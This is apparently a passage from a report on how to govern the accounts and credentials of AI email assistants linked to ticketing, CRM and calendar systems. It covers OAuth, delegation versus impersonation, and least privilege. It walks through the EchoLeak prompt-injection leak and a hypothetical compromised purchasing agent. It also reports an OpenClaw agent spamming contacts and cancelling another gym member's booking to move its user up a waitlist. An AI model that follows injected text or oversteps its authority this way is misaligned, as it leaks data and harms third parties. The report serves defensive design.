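# Governing the service identity of an AI assistant that connects email to ticketing, CRM and calendar systems

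## Accounts for software, and how an email assistant comes to hold one

An AI assistant for business email is a program, built around a language model, that reads incoming messages and does the work they call for in other systems. These are usually a ticketing system, which tracks requests and faults; a customer relationship management (CRM) system, which holds a company's records on its customers; and a calendar. The assistant reads from or writes to each system through a software link called a connector. These systems do not give unknown programs access, so the assistant needs a non-human identity, which is an account or credential that software uses to sign in to other systems. The identity the assistant signs in with is its service identity. Most decisions about governing the assistant are decisions about that account.

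### Identity, authentication and authorisation

An identity here is the entry a system uses to tell one account from another, such as a username or an email address. Authentication is proving the right to use that identity. People do this with a password or a code on a phone, and software does it with a secret string or a cryptographic key. Authorisation is the decision about what the account may do. A sales clerk who types the right password into the CRM has been authenticated but may not be authorised to delete a customer's record.

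*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) reduces the matter to whether a given agent may perform a given action, on behalf of a given entity, at a given time. Authentication establishes only the identities involved. The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online sign-in. In this literature, an agent is software that uses a language model to decide on actions and carry them out, which includes an email assistant that opens tickets.

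Entra ID, Microsoft's directory service for company accounts, requires a "security principal" for every user and every application that needs access. This directory entry holds the user's or application's permissions, and Entra ID uses it at sign-in and when the user or application requests data.

### The forms a non-human identity takes

According to Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview*, a service account is typically used by an application rather than a person, and it has its own email address. Google Cloud's guide to managing these accounts explains that they have no password and that nobody can sign in with them through a browser. A program can prove its right to use the account with a private key, but Google prefers that an administrator attach the account to the machine on which the program runs. Because the account does not belong to an employee, a company's routine for closing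 leavers' accounts does not cover it. An administrator can also permit another account, such as a person's, to act as the service account, which gives it some or all of the service account's access.

Microsoft represents a program with two kinds of object. A developer who registers an application creates an application object, a template that describes the program. Each organisation that uses the program then gets a service principal, a local copy in its own directory that holds the permissions its administrators have approved. In Microsoft's example, one company builds an HR application and two others use it, which makes one application object and three service principals, one for each company. Like those two customers, a company that buys its email assistant from a vendor controls what the program may do in its own directory but not the program itself.

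Some business systems have no separate account type for software, so administrators create an ordinary user record, often called an integration user, for the program to log in with. Others issue an API key, a fixed string that a program sends with each request to the service's API, the interface through which programs call it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US standards agency, objects that a key does not prove identity, because any person or program that obtains it can use it. The post adds that a key tends to give access to the whole service, with no way to allow one kind of request and refuse another.

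OAuth, the common standard for giving one application limited access to another, grew out of a similar complaint about passwords. People used to give an outside application their password so that it could use their data. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems this caused. The application had to store the password, usually in readable form, and it gained overly broad access. The owner could shut out one application only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too.

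OAuth puts an authorisation server between the software requesting access and the service that holds the data. Suppose an administrator wants an assistant to read a shared mailbox. The assistant's software sends the administrator's browser to the mail provider's authorisation server. The administrator signs in there, so the assistant never receives the password, and approves the request. The server returns a temporary code, which the software exchanges for an access token, a string that represents the approval. The software presents this token to the mail server each time it fetches a message.

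What the token allows depends on its scopes. A scope is a named permission attached to a credential, such as "read mail" or "edit contacts". An assistant's grant is the set of permissions it receives, whether or not it uses them. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a revision still in draft in September 2026, leaves the names and meanings of scopes to each provider, so two systems may use similar names for quite different permissions. It also notes that the authorisation server can apply the company's policy once, when it creates the token, after which the system holding the data need only check that the token is valid. A policy change may therefore have no effect on a token already in circulation until that token expires.

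Short lifetimes limit that gap. They also limit the damage from theft, since the usual access token is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. Hardt and colleagues recommend tokens that work only for a sender who can also prove knowledge of a separate secret.

An assistant that runs all day cannot ask an administrator for approval every hour, so it uses a refresh token. This is a long-lived credential that the software sends only to the authorisation server, to obtain new short-lived access tokens with the same scopes or fewer. The server decides how long the refresh token lasts. One policy that Hardt and colleagues mention extends it for as long as the software uses it at least once every seven days. Under that policy, an assistant that checks its mailbox daily never has to ask again, so a single approval gives it standing access, meaning permission that stays in force between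 tasks.

OAuth's client credentials grant also lets a program obtain a token without a user taking part. The program authenticates as itself, and the token covers access that somebody arranged beforehand. Whether an assistant should use its own permissions in this way or those of a named user is a separate choice that greatly affects accountability.

### What separates an assistant from a script

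Companies have given accounts to software for decades. A typical example is a nightly script that copies new web form entries into the ticketing system, then stops. An assistant could use the same kind of service account, and South treats an agent that calls outside services as a client application subject to the established authentication and authorisation rules. The assistant differs from the script in what determines the account's actions.

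A developer fixes a script's steps in advance, whereas an agentic system can decide its workflow while it runs, according to the task and the input. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, names this as one of the main differences from traditional software. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft, describes this behavior as a loop in which the software takes in instructions, fetches further context because of them, processes the result, perhaps acts, and responds. If a customer's email lacks a booking number, an assistant may search the CRM by surname, find two matches and open an old ticket to tell them apart before continuing, though no developer specified that sequence.

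This makes permissions harder to set. A script's author can list every request the script will make and ask for only the permissions those requests need, but an assistant's developer can only predict them. Booth and colleagues have asked industry how to establish least privilege (only the permissions the job needs, for only as long as it needs them) when the required actions are not fully predictable. The question has no official answer yet. The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, has published a summary of the comments and is still collecting feedback, according to its web page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

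The other difference is the input. The nightly script receives a date in a date field and a name in a name field. An email assistant receives prose from anyone who knows its address, and the language model processes that prose together with the company's instructions. South contrasts older software, where button clicks and form entries are clear, recordable signs of what the user wants, with an agent that has to work out both its task and the limits of its authority from a forwarded email thread.

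Prompt injection occurs when an assistant follows text in the material it reads as if its user had given the instruction. According to OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the text need not be visible to a human reader, as long as the model processes it.

Kim and colleagues distinguish direct prompt injection, in which an attacker controls part of what the user submits, from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in outside material that the agent later retrieves. A hostile email in a support mailbox is indirect, and the attacker needs no account at the company. The survey also grades agents by the outside data they take in, from none, to sources fixed in advance, to arbitrary material. An agent that reads mail sent to a public support address takes in arbitrary material.

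Microsoft concludes that the old account types no longer fit AI agents. It describes service principals as built for "static, deterministic workloads", advises against using them for agents, and offers a new type, the agent identity, which records a human sponsor and appears in logs as an agent. Microsoft also argues elsewhere that agents may exist for minutes and that an automated workflow may create and destroy them thousands of times a day. That argument has little force for an email assistant that runs for years. Microsoft also sells licences for the product it recommends. Still, the case for recording a sponsor and identifying the agent in logs applies to a long-lived assistant too, whichever vendor's account it uses.

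### One product, several credentials

In practice, an assistant seldom has just one account. Jitterbit, which sells integration software, documents an "Account Intelligence Agent" for sales staff in enough detail to count its credentials. The agent answers questions that staff send through the chat service Slack about their open tasks and reports in Salesforce, a CRM. It also polls a dedicated Gmail inbox for meeting notes. It sends the linked document to a language model to extract the attendees and action items, then creates matching tasks and events in Salesforce.

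| System | What the agent holds | Limits in the setup instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | OAuth client ID and secret, refresh token | Read-only scopes for mail and for Google Drive |
| Google Docs | Service account with a private key | A role for the account, for example Viewer |
| Salesforce | Username, password and security token; also an OAuth client ID and secret for reports | Permission to read tasks, events, contacts and reports, and to create tasks and events |
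| Slack | Bot token | Scopes in a ready-made configuration file |
| Azure OpenAI (the language model) | API key | None stated |
| Jitterbit's own data store | Access token | None stated |

This one product uses nearly every form of credential, and some restrict access more than others. The Gmail token has read-only scopes, so it cannot send or delete anything. The Salesforce connection, through which the agent writes, uses a username and password, the arrangement OAuth was designed to replace. Jitterbit lists the permissions that the Salesforce user needs, but the password does not restrict the connection to them. If an administrator enters the login of a user with wider rights, the agent's connection has those rights too.

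Staff who ask for their tasks see only their own, because the workflow matches the sender's Slack email address to a Salesforce user and searches for that user's tasks. But the setup uses one Salesforce login for everyone, so this restriction appears to come from how Jitterbit built the search, not from any limit on what the login can retrieve.

The product also falls between a script and a full assistant. For chat requests, the model selects a tool from a small set. The meeting-notes process runs in a fixed order and accepts mail from only one configured sender, but what someone typed in the notes still determines which records the agent creates in the CRM.

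### A customer asks to move a visit

An example company has 400 staff, ten of them technicians who visit customers. Each member of staff has a mailbox and a calendar, and the company also has one shared support mailbox, making 401 mailboxes and 400 calendars. The CRM holds 50,000 contacts, and the ticketing system has separate projects for support, HR and IT. The company's email assistant has one service identity, which the mail, ticketing, CRM and calendar systems all accept. An assistant with a separate login for each system, like Jitterbit's, would be in much the same position, since one program would hold all the logins.

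A customer emails the support address asking to move a technician's visit from Thursday to the following week. The assistant handles the request in five steps.

| Step | System | What the task touches |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | Mail | One message in the support mailbox |
| Open a ticket | Ticketing | One new ticket in the support project |
| Look up the customer | CRM | One contact out of 50,000 |
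| Book a new slot | Calendar | Up to ten technicians' calendars, and one changed booking |
| Reply | Mail | One message from the support mailbox |

At each step, the assistant's software presents a credential, and the receiving system checks it and the permissions attached to it. Those permissions may extend far beyond what the right-hand column lists, which matters mainly when something goes wrong.

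The customer has no account in any of the four systems. The assistant uses the sender's address to find a contact record, but the address does not prove who wrote the message, and none of the five steps authenticates that person. The assistant makes each resulting change with permissions that the company gave to its own software.

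## How the identity boundary widens when the assistant starts to act

An assistant's identity boundary is everything its identity can read or change, across all the systems that accept it. More exactly, it is a set of pairs, each an operation and a record, such as "read this message" or "edit that contact". A pair belongs to the set if the system holding the record would carry out the operation when the assistant presented its credential, even if the assistant has never tried it. In the example company, moving a visit involves one contact, but the boundary includes all 50,000 because the CRM would return any of them.

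The identity boundary is different from the network boundary, which is the line between a company's own machines and the outside world that firewalls usually guard. Online mail and CRM services sit outside the network boundary and accept a valid token from anywhere unless an administrator restricts them by location. An administrator who adds "edit contacts" to the assistant's grant changes nothing on the network, but the assistant can now edit 50,000 records.

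A product's feature list describes what the vendor built the assistant to do, but the identity boundary also includes anything else the assistant's permissions allow. Jitterbit's sales agent, for example, shows staff only their own tasks, but its shared Salesforce login may be able to retrieve everyone's. Buyers comparing assistants therefore have to look at permissions as well as features.

### Four stages of the example

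Suppose the company introduces its assistant in four stages, each time with the narrowest grant that lets it do the work.

| Stage | Can read | Can change | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Summarise a mailbox on request | One employee's mailbox | Nothing | The employee who asked |
| 2. Sort all support mail unattended | The whole support mailbox | Nothing | The support team, on a digest page in the assistant's app |
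| 3. Write to tickets and the CRM | Support mailbox, support tickets, 50,000 contacts | Support tickets and contacts | Everyone who uses those two systems |
| 4. Book visits and send replies | As at stage 3, plus ten technicians' calendars | As at stage 3, plus those calendars and outgoing mail from the support address | Technicians, customers and anyone else the assistant writes to |

The amount of readable mail may hardly change between stages one and two, since each involves a single mailbox, but who can start the assistant does change. At stage one, an employee asks a question and reads the answer. At stage two, the assistant runs whenever a message arrives, so anyone who knows the support address can start it, with no employee watching.

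At stage three, the assistant's output remains in use after the task ends. A wrong phone number in the CRM misleads every colleague who later opens the record, and the assistant may retrieve it a month later as a fact about the customer. A poor summary misleads only one reader, who can check it against the mailbox. Ticketing systems can also email a customer when someone adds a comment, so if a company has switched that on, the assistant's comments already reach people outside the company at this stage.

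Stage four makes commitments to those people. The reply goes out under the company's name, and the booking sends a technician to somebody's door.

Even the narrowest grant gives the assistant wide access to the CRM. Any customer may write in, so the assistant must be able to read every contact at all times unless the company can narrow access for each request.

### The six agencies on excess permission

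Companies often grant more than the table allows, as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* points out. CISA (2026), the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, announced the guidance on 1 May 2026 with its co-authors: the Australian directorate's cyber security centre, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

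The agencies hold that the privileges, or permissions, an organisation assigns to an agent directly determine how much risk the agent can introduce. They call it "privilege compromise" when an agent gains more access rights than its function needs. This can happen without a break-in, through a misconfiguration or a role the agent inherits by accident.

The agencies give two examples of overly broad permission: a calendar bot with access to all meeting data instead of only the requesting user's, and an email assistant with write access to any inbox. The example company could make both mistakes at stage four by choosing the broader of two settings, which would open 400 calendars instead of ten and 401 mailboxes instead of one. Nobody would notice from the assistant's daily work, because it would book visits and answer support mail as before.

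In a longer scenario in the guidance, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and evaluates those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Before the attack, the organisation had already made the minor tool as powerful as the purchasing agent, and it had no later review that might have caught this.

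This scenario and the others in the guidance are hypothetical, so they show how excessive access can cause harm but not how often it does. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. Taken literally, this would probably stop the example company before stage three, since 50,000 customers' details are hard to call non-sensitive. The guidance is meant for industry as well as for governments and operators of critical infrastructure, but a boiler repair firm may reasonably accept more risk than a power grid operator. The agencies' advice to deploy in phases, increasing access and autonomy with experience, suits both. It also makes each of the four stages a separate decision that the company can refuse or reverse.

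### Sixteen flows, of which the task needs five

If an assistant can read from one system and write to another, data can move from the first to the second, whether or not anybody intended it. The number of possible flows is therefore the number of readable sources times the number of writable outputs.

A flow is a path from one source the assistant can read to one output it can write to. At stage one the assistant has one source and no writable outputs, so it has no flows, and stage two also has none. At stage three it reads mail, tickets and contacts and writes to tickets and contacts, which gives six flows. At stage four it has four sources and four outputs, which gives 16 flows, and moving a customer's visit needs five of them.

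| From | To a ticket | To the CRM | To a calendar | To a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Needed: the request | No purpose | Needed: the preferred week | No purpose |
| Ticket | No purpose | No purpose | No purpose | Needed: the reference number |
| CRM | Needed: the customer's details | No purpose | No purpose | No purpose |
| Calendar | No purpose | No purpose | No purpose | Needed: the new time |

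The assistant's access allows the other 11 flows, but its task doesn't require them. One or two of these classifications are debatable. For instance, a reply that quotes the customer's own message would add a sixth needed flow. The unneeded flows also vary in risk. Copying text from one ticket to another mostly adds clutter, but the flow from the CRM to a reply can send one customer's details to another.

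No flow in the CRM column is needed, because moving a visit changes nothing in the CRM. The company gave the assistant permission to edit contacts for some other job, perhaps updating phone numbers, but a single service identity has the permissions for all its jobs during each of them. Without that permission there would be 12 flows, seven of them surplus.

Blocking all 11 surplus flows would still leave seven possible flows, two more than the five permitted, because data can pass through one permitted flow and then another. Customer details may go from the CRM to a ticket, and ticket contents may go into a reply, so the dangerous flow from the CRM to a reply is still possible in two steps. Email text can reach a reply in the same way.

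The count also ignores how much data moves along each flow. In *AgentRaft*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this for agents that were not under attack. They built a test environment from 6,675 real tools (functions an agent can call, such as "read file" or "send email") and mapped the chains through which data could pass from a tool that retrieves it to one that sends it on. For each chain, they generated five requests specifying which data the user wanted sent, then recorded what arrived. They counted an item as over-exposed if it came from the source but the user had not meant to send it and the receiving tool did not need it. A panel of language models judged this, and its judgements closely matched the researchers' own labels on a sample of 400 requests.

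In office collaboration, the scenario closest to the example company, 94 of 154 chains (61%) passed on more than the task required. Across all four scenarios, 347 of 608 chains (57%) did so. The office collaboration rate is lower when counted by request, at 321 of 770 (42%). In those 321 requests, nearly two thirds of the data fields sent were unnecessary. In the study's opening example, a user wants an agent to email a payment date to an auditor, and the agent also sends the card number and security code.

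Lin and colleagues wrote their requests to lead agents through particular chains, so the percentages do not measure how often this happens in a working company. The results still show that data can leak through a flow that has a purpose. For example, the flow from the CRM to a ticket is on the list of five, and an assistant that pastes the whole contact record into the ticket, including credit notes, has used only that flow.

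### Reading can already leak

All this suggests that acting differs in kind from reading, but a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, is strong evidence that a company can't relax even while its assistant only reads. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the original disclosure, published for Aim Labs, a security research group. Copilot could search an employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats to answer their questions, but according to *EchoLeak*, an academic case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), it could not send email on its own.

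Even so, an outsider could extract data by sending an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot might retrieve that email along with internal material and follow the instructions by putting confidential data into a reference to outside content in its answer. The employee's app fetched that content automatically to display the answer, and the request carried the data to the attacker without the employee having to click anything.

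Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and both made it public on 11 June. Ravia reports that Microsoft found no affected customers. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, also lists no exploitation in its copy of the flaw's public catalogue entry, CVE-2025-32711. EchoLeak was therefore a demonstration, though on a widely used product. In June 2026 The Next Web covered SearchLeak, another chain of Copilot flaws, which could have let an attacker steal emails, calendar entries and files after a single click.

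So the count of zero outputs at stage one is too low. It includes only the outputs that the company knowingly granted, and the screen that displays the answer can be another. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a comment published under Ravia's title, attributes the danger to a combination of private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. A read-only assistant for business mail has the first two by design, and the company cannot be sure that it lacks the third.

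At stage four, the company supplies the third itself. The EchoLeak email had to get past a filter for injected instructions, a rule that removed outside links, and a restriction on where the app could load images from. Microsoft closed the path with some loss of function. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip certain links and embedded images from outside content. They also describe reported options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts, which may make it miss relevant information. Neither measure would be enough for a support assistant that sends replies, because its job is to read outsiders' messages and send text back. Letting the assistant act as well as read therefore makes an existing leak risk much easier to exploit.

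An assistant that can change records does differ in kind from one that only reads them. The CVE entry carries two severity scores out of ten, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both rate the loss of confidentiality as high. Microsoft rates the damage to data integrity, meaning unauthorised changes, as "low", while the database lists it as "none". A similar email could make a stage-three assistant close a ticket or overwrite a contact, which a summary cannot do. Strangers can cause such changes only if the assistant already has permission to make them.

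### Staff already have the access

A manager may object that none of this is new, because a support clerk already reads the mailbox, looks up customers, changes bookings and writes back, and the company accepts the risk. The objection has some force, since under the narrowest grant one clerk at the example company might well hold every permission in the stage-four row.

EchoLeak is a good test of the objection, because Copilot had exactly the access it describes and could read only what the employee using it could read. An employee who received the attacker's email would have seen a strange request from outside and had little reason to look for confidential files to satisfy it. Copilot combined the email with those files and produced the leak. Giving an assistant the same permissions as an employee therefore does not ensure that it will handle what it reads as the employee would.

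Giving the assistant its own account raises another problem, because it may act for people who have less access than it does. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes an organisation that gives an agent write access across the file system so that it can install software updates. A user outside the IT team asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs. The user had no right to delete them, but the system checked only the agent's permissions. At the example company, any technician who can query the assistant may in effect have the clerk's access to 50,000 contacts.

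The agencies add that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents, and that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. A colleague would probably ask about a clerk's odd replies after the first few, but an assistant with the same fault can answer the whole mailbox overnight.

### Harm without an attacker

One new permission took Chris Boyd's AI assistant from reading to acting. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, had set up OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to send a news digest to his own inbox each morning. After he gave it access to Apple's iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife, and others to random contacts. Boyd blamed badly made software, and he may be right, but the same software had produced a harmless digest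 until it could write to other people.

Another OpenClaw user, Andrew Bird of Melbourne, asked the assistant to book a place in a popular pilates class. The case became public in August 2026; SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of a BBC report, dates the events to April. Bird had already used the assistant for email, calendar and restaurant bookings. It found a way round the gym's limit on advance booking and reserved classes months ahead. Bird then wondered whether it could move him up the waiting list for another class. The assistant found that the gym's system did not check whose reservation a user was cancelling, and it cancelled the reservation of the person at the top of the list. Bird moved from fourth place to third. The assistant could not undo the cancellation when he asked, so he had it write a report to alert the gym to the flaw.

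The story rests largely on Bird's own account, given in a blog post he has since deleted. He declined to speak to the BBC. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a statement on the case on 11 August, the day after ABC News reported it. It classed the behaviour as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user meant.

For the identity boundary, the gym's missing check matters more than the agent's motives. Bird had authorised the assistant to manage his own bookings. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) also reports that the system had no safeguard against one user cancelling another's place. The assistant could therefore cancel anyone's booking. The boundary depends on which requests the receiving systems refuse, so a list of granted permissions can understate how wide it is. An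 ordinary gym member could also have cancelled other people's bookings but would probably never have discovered this, whereas an assistant that tries one route after another to finish a task is much more likely to.

The example company's assistant could cause harm even without a flaw. It has legitimate permission to change ten technicians' calendars, which hold other customers' visits. If a customer asked for a slot the following week and none was free, the assistant could move somebody else's appointment to make room, and the calendar system would accept the change as valid. The agencies recommend classing an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, with a person approving those that would do serious harm or be hard to undo. The stage-four permissions differ in how easily their effects can be undone. A colleague who notices the displaced appointment can put it back if a record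 of the old time survives, but cannot recall the email that confirmed the slot to the first customer.

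## Acting as itself, acting for a user, and posing as a user

When the example company's assistant moves an appointment, the calendar system must determine whose permissions apply. An assistant acts as itself when it presents only its own credential and the system checks only that credential's permissions. In delegation, the assistant acts for a named person, and the system can identify both of them. In impersonation, the assistant acts as a person, and the system cannot distinguish it from that person.

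### What a request can do in each mode

Effective permission is what a request can do once every limit on it applies. It depends on three sets. Like the identity boundary, each set consists of pairs of an operation and a record. G is the assistant's grant, U is everything the user may do, and P is everything company policy allows. The sign ∩ means the overlap between sets.

Under delegation, a request succeeds only if it lies in all three sets, so the effective permission is U ∩ G ∩ P. When the assistant acts as itself, no user's rights limit it, and the effective permission is G ∩ P. If it can impersonate any user v, it gets that user's rights within the grant, U(v) ∩ G. Its total reach is then the union of these sets over all users, which includes every record that at least one user could reach with an operation in the grant.

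Suppose the company's administrator chose the broader calendar setting, so the grant covers all 400 calendars. A company rule lets the assistant change only the ten technicians' calendars. One technician, who may edit only his own calendar, asks the assistant to move a visit.

| Mode | Effective permission | Calendars the assistant could change |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation from the technician | U ∩ G ∩ P | 1 |
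| Own identity | G ∩ P | 10 |
| Impersonation | U(v) ∩ G for a chosen user v | 1 at a time if staff edit only their own, 400 in total |

The rule about technicians' calendars has no effect in the last row. The calendar system treats the change as an employee editing her own calendar, so it applies whatever rules cover her and cannot apply a rule about the assistant.

With the same grant and policy, delegation never allows more than the assistant's own identity does, because U only removes permissions. In practice, though, the grants often differ. A grant for delegated use has to cover whatever any user may ask for, while a company can limit the grant for a single unattended job to what that job needs. An assistant limited to ten calendars under its own identity can do less harm than one with a broad grant working for an office manager who may edit all 400.

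### Microsoft Graph and Google Workspace

Microsoft Graph is the interface through which programs reach the mail, calendars and files in Microsoft 365. It offers delegated permissions, for a program working with a signed-in user, and application permissions, for a program working without one. Many permissions come in both types under the same name. As a delegated permission, Mail.Read lets the program read the signed-in user's mailbox. As an application permission, it lets the program read every mailbox in the organisation, 401 at the example company, unless an administrator separately restricts it. Only an administrator can approve an application permission of this kind, but the approval screen describes the difference in only a few words.

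With Microsoft's application permission to send mail, an assistant can act as itself towards the mail system while posing as an employee to the recipient. Microsoft's systems can identify the program that made the request because the token names the program and no user. But the program can send the message from any employee's address, and a customer who receives it sees only that employee's name.

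Google Workspace handles this differently because its service accounts have no Gmail inbox. A colleague can share a calendar with a service account's address, and the account then reads it under its own identity. For mail, the company can have the inbox's user approve access through OAuth, as Jitterbit does for its sales agent's dedicated inbox, or turn on domain-wide delegation.

To do that, an administrator enters the service account's identifier in the Workspace admin console with a list of scopes. The program then writes a short statement that names a user, signs it with the service account's key and sends it to Google's authorisation server. The server returns an access token for that user, and Gmail and Calendar apply the user's rights to every request made with it. Although this is called "delegation", the program is impersonating the user. The administrator approves scopes rather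 than individual users, so a program with a mail scope can reach any user's mailbox in the company by changing the name in the statement.

Impersonation also happens without an administrator's involvement, when people give an assistant their passwords. NIST calls this a common pattern and says that running an assistant on an employee's own computer under the employee's account has the same effect. The OpenID Foundation (2026) gave NIST the example of email assistants that sign in with a person's credentials, so that the log shows the person. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities of their own, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys and the rest let them inherit human credentials.

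### Exchanging one token for another

Delegation needs a credential that names two parties. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth and many other internet standards, defined a way to obtain one in RFC 8693, its token exchange standard of 2020. Suppose Nora Pell, a support clerk, opens the customer's message and tells the assistant to deal with it. To look up the customer in the CRM, the assistant's software goes through these steps:

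1. Nora signs in through the company's authorisation server, and the software receives a token that identifies her. The standard calls this the subject token.
2. The software obtains a second token that identifies the assistant, called the actor token.
3. It sends both tokens to the authorisation server and requests a new one for the CRM, with permission to read contacts.
4. The server checks that both tokens are genuine and current, that the assistant may act for Nora, and that the requested scope lies within the grant. It can issue a narrower scope than the software requested.
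5. The server returns the new token, and the software presents it to the CRM.

The new token is a signed set of named fields, which the standard calls claims.

| Claim | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | `company-sign-in` | The server that issued the token |
| `sub` | `nora.pell` | The person for whom the assistant acts |
| `act` | `{ "sub": "email-assistant" }` | The party that is acting |
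| `aud` | `crm` | The system that should accept the token |
| `scope` | `contacts.read` | The permitted operation |
| `exp` | `1796119500` | Expiry, in seconds since the start of 1970: 10:05 UTC on 1 December 2026 |

The CRM checks the token's signature, target system, expiry time and scope. It should then look up whether Nora may read the contact. The authorisation server enforces the grant and the policy when it issues the token, but usually only the CRM records which contacts Nora may read. If the CRM skips that lookup, the token still names her but the effective permission is G ∩ P.

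Token exchange can also produce impersonation. If the software sends only Nora's token and the server issues a new one without an `act` claim, the CRM treats the request as coming from Nora. The standard allows both delegation and impersonation, and the company's server settings determine which one it gets.

Each of the other systems needs its own token, so moving a visit takes four, one each for mail, ticketing, the CRM and the calendar. A stolen CRM token can't open a calendar and expires within minutes.

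Delegation is harder to govern when the assistant passes part of the work to another agent, such as a scheduling agent run by another vendor. RFC 8693 lets the server nest one `act` claim inside another, so the token can list the scheduling agent, then the assistant, then Nora. The receiving system bases its decision only on Nora and the current actor, and earlier actors are listed only for information. Otsuka and colleagues state that each handover in such a chain may narrow the permitted actions but must never widen them. They judge that OAuth manages one handover well, but find no deployed standard for checking a longer chain. NIST points to a draft called Transaction Tokens as one attempt to carry the original limits through the chain.

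A related problem arises even with a single assistant if the CRM is an online service whose own authorisation server does not accept tokens from the company's server. Under the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, a draft of the IETF's OAuth working group, the company's sign-in server issues a signed statement about the user and the requesting software, addressed to the CRM's authorisation server. The software presents the statement there and receives an ordinary access token for the CRM. This lets the company's administrators decide centrally which software may reach which service, and Nora does not have to approve each connection.

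### Night mail, shared mailboxes, junior staff and leavers

The walk-through above depends on Nora being at work. A request to move a visit may arrive at 3 a.m., when no employee is signed in and the software therefore has no subject token to exchange. The customer has no account, so the customer's U is empty, and delegation from the customer would permit nothing.

Letting the assistant act as itself overnight is more accurate than letting it use a refresh token that Nora approved earlier. With the token, the CRM would record the assistant as acting for Nora, who was asleep and had never seen the message. When the assistant acts as itself, only G ∩ P limits it, so the company has to keep that grant small.

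Another option is to ask a person to approve the action. South recommends a protocol called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, in which the authorisation server sends an approval request to the person's phone or other device, with a short description of the action. The agent can do other work while it waits. It gets the decision by checking back periodically, by receiving a notice that the decision is ready, or by receiving the result directly.

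Otsuka and colleagues object that such approvals cannot keep up with autonomous agents. NIST also worries about people who approve by reflex, and compares them to victims of attackers who send sign-in prompts to a phone until its owner accepts one. Both objections depend on the volume of requests. The example company has only ten technicians, so a clerk has time to properly read each request to move a visit, which would not be true at a firm with a thousand. The company could let the assistant open the ticket and look up the contact as itself at 3 a.m., then hold the new booking and the reply until Nora approves them at eight. The booking and reply could then go through with tokens that name her.

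When the assistant works for a whole team through a shared support mailbox, it is unclear whose rights should count as U. South finds that no popular protocol supports agents that serve several people with different permissions. OAuth was designed for one user's approval at a time. If the assistant used the rights of whoever happened to open the message, the result of the same request would depend on who opened it. If it combined everyone's rights, each clerk would gain access to whatever any colleague could see.

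South's general advice is to keep an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will see its output. Applied strictly to a team, this limits the assistant to the rights that all the readers share. If only three of five support clerks may see credit notes, the assistant may not copy a credit note into a ticket that all five can read. The rule is safe but loses information, and adding one reader with few rights to a ticket reduces what the assistant may write there. Booth and colleagues leave a version of this problem open when they ask how a company should judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether a user may see the combined result.

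Delegation helps most when an employee has fewer rights than the assistant. Suppose the CRM lets a technician see only the customers on his own list, and he asks the assistant for another customer's phone number. If the assistant uses a delegated token, the CRM denies the request, as it would if he searched himself. If the assistant uses its own token, the CRM returns the number, as in the agencies' example of the deleted firewall logs. The assistant is then a confused deputy, a program induced to use its permissions for someone who lacks them.

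Many products handle this with a filter in their own workflow, as Jitterbit's agent appears to do. That works as long as every path through the product applies the filter. A check inside the CRM covers requests the developer did not foresee, which matters more when a language model chooses the requests.

Delegation offers less protection when the requester has broad rights. If a director asks the assistant to summarise the day's mail, U is large, and an instruction hidden in one message, as in EchoLeak, could reach much more than it could with a clerk's rights.

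The last case is an employee who leaves. If the assistant's overnight work depends on Nora's refresh token, closing her account should soon stop it, because the authorisation server will no longer renew access for her. The company was right to close her account, but it may learn from unanswered customers that the support mailbox depended on her access. If the assistant ran under its own identity, it would keep working, and so would any job Nora had set up, even if nobody else knew about it.

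With domain-wide delegation, when an employee leaves, the program can no longer act as her but can name another employee in its next request. South advises companies not to tie an agent's management to a single user's workflow, and to plan for transferring the agent's ownership.

### A separate identity, a person's authority, or both

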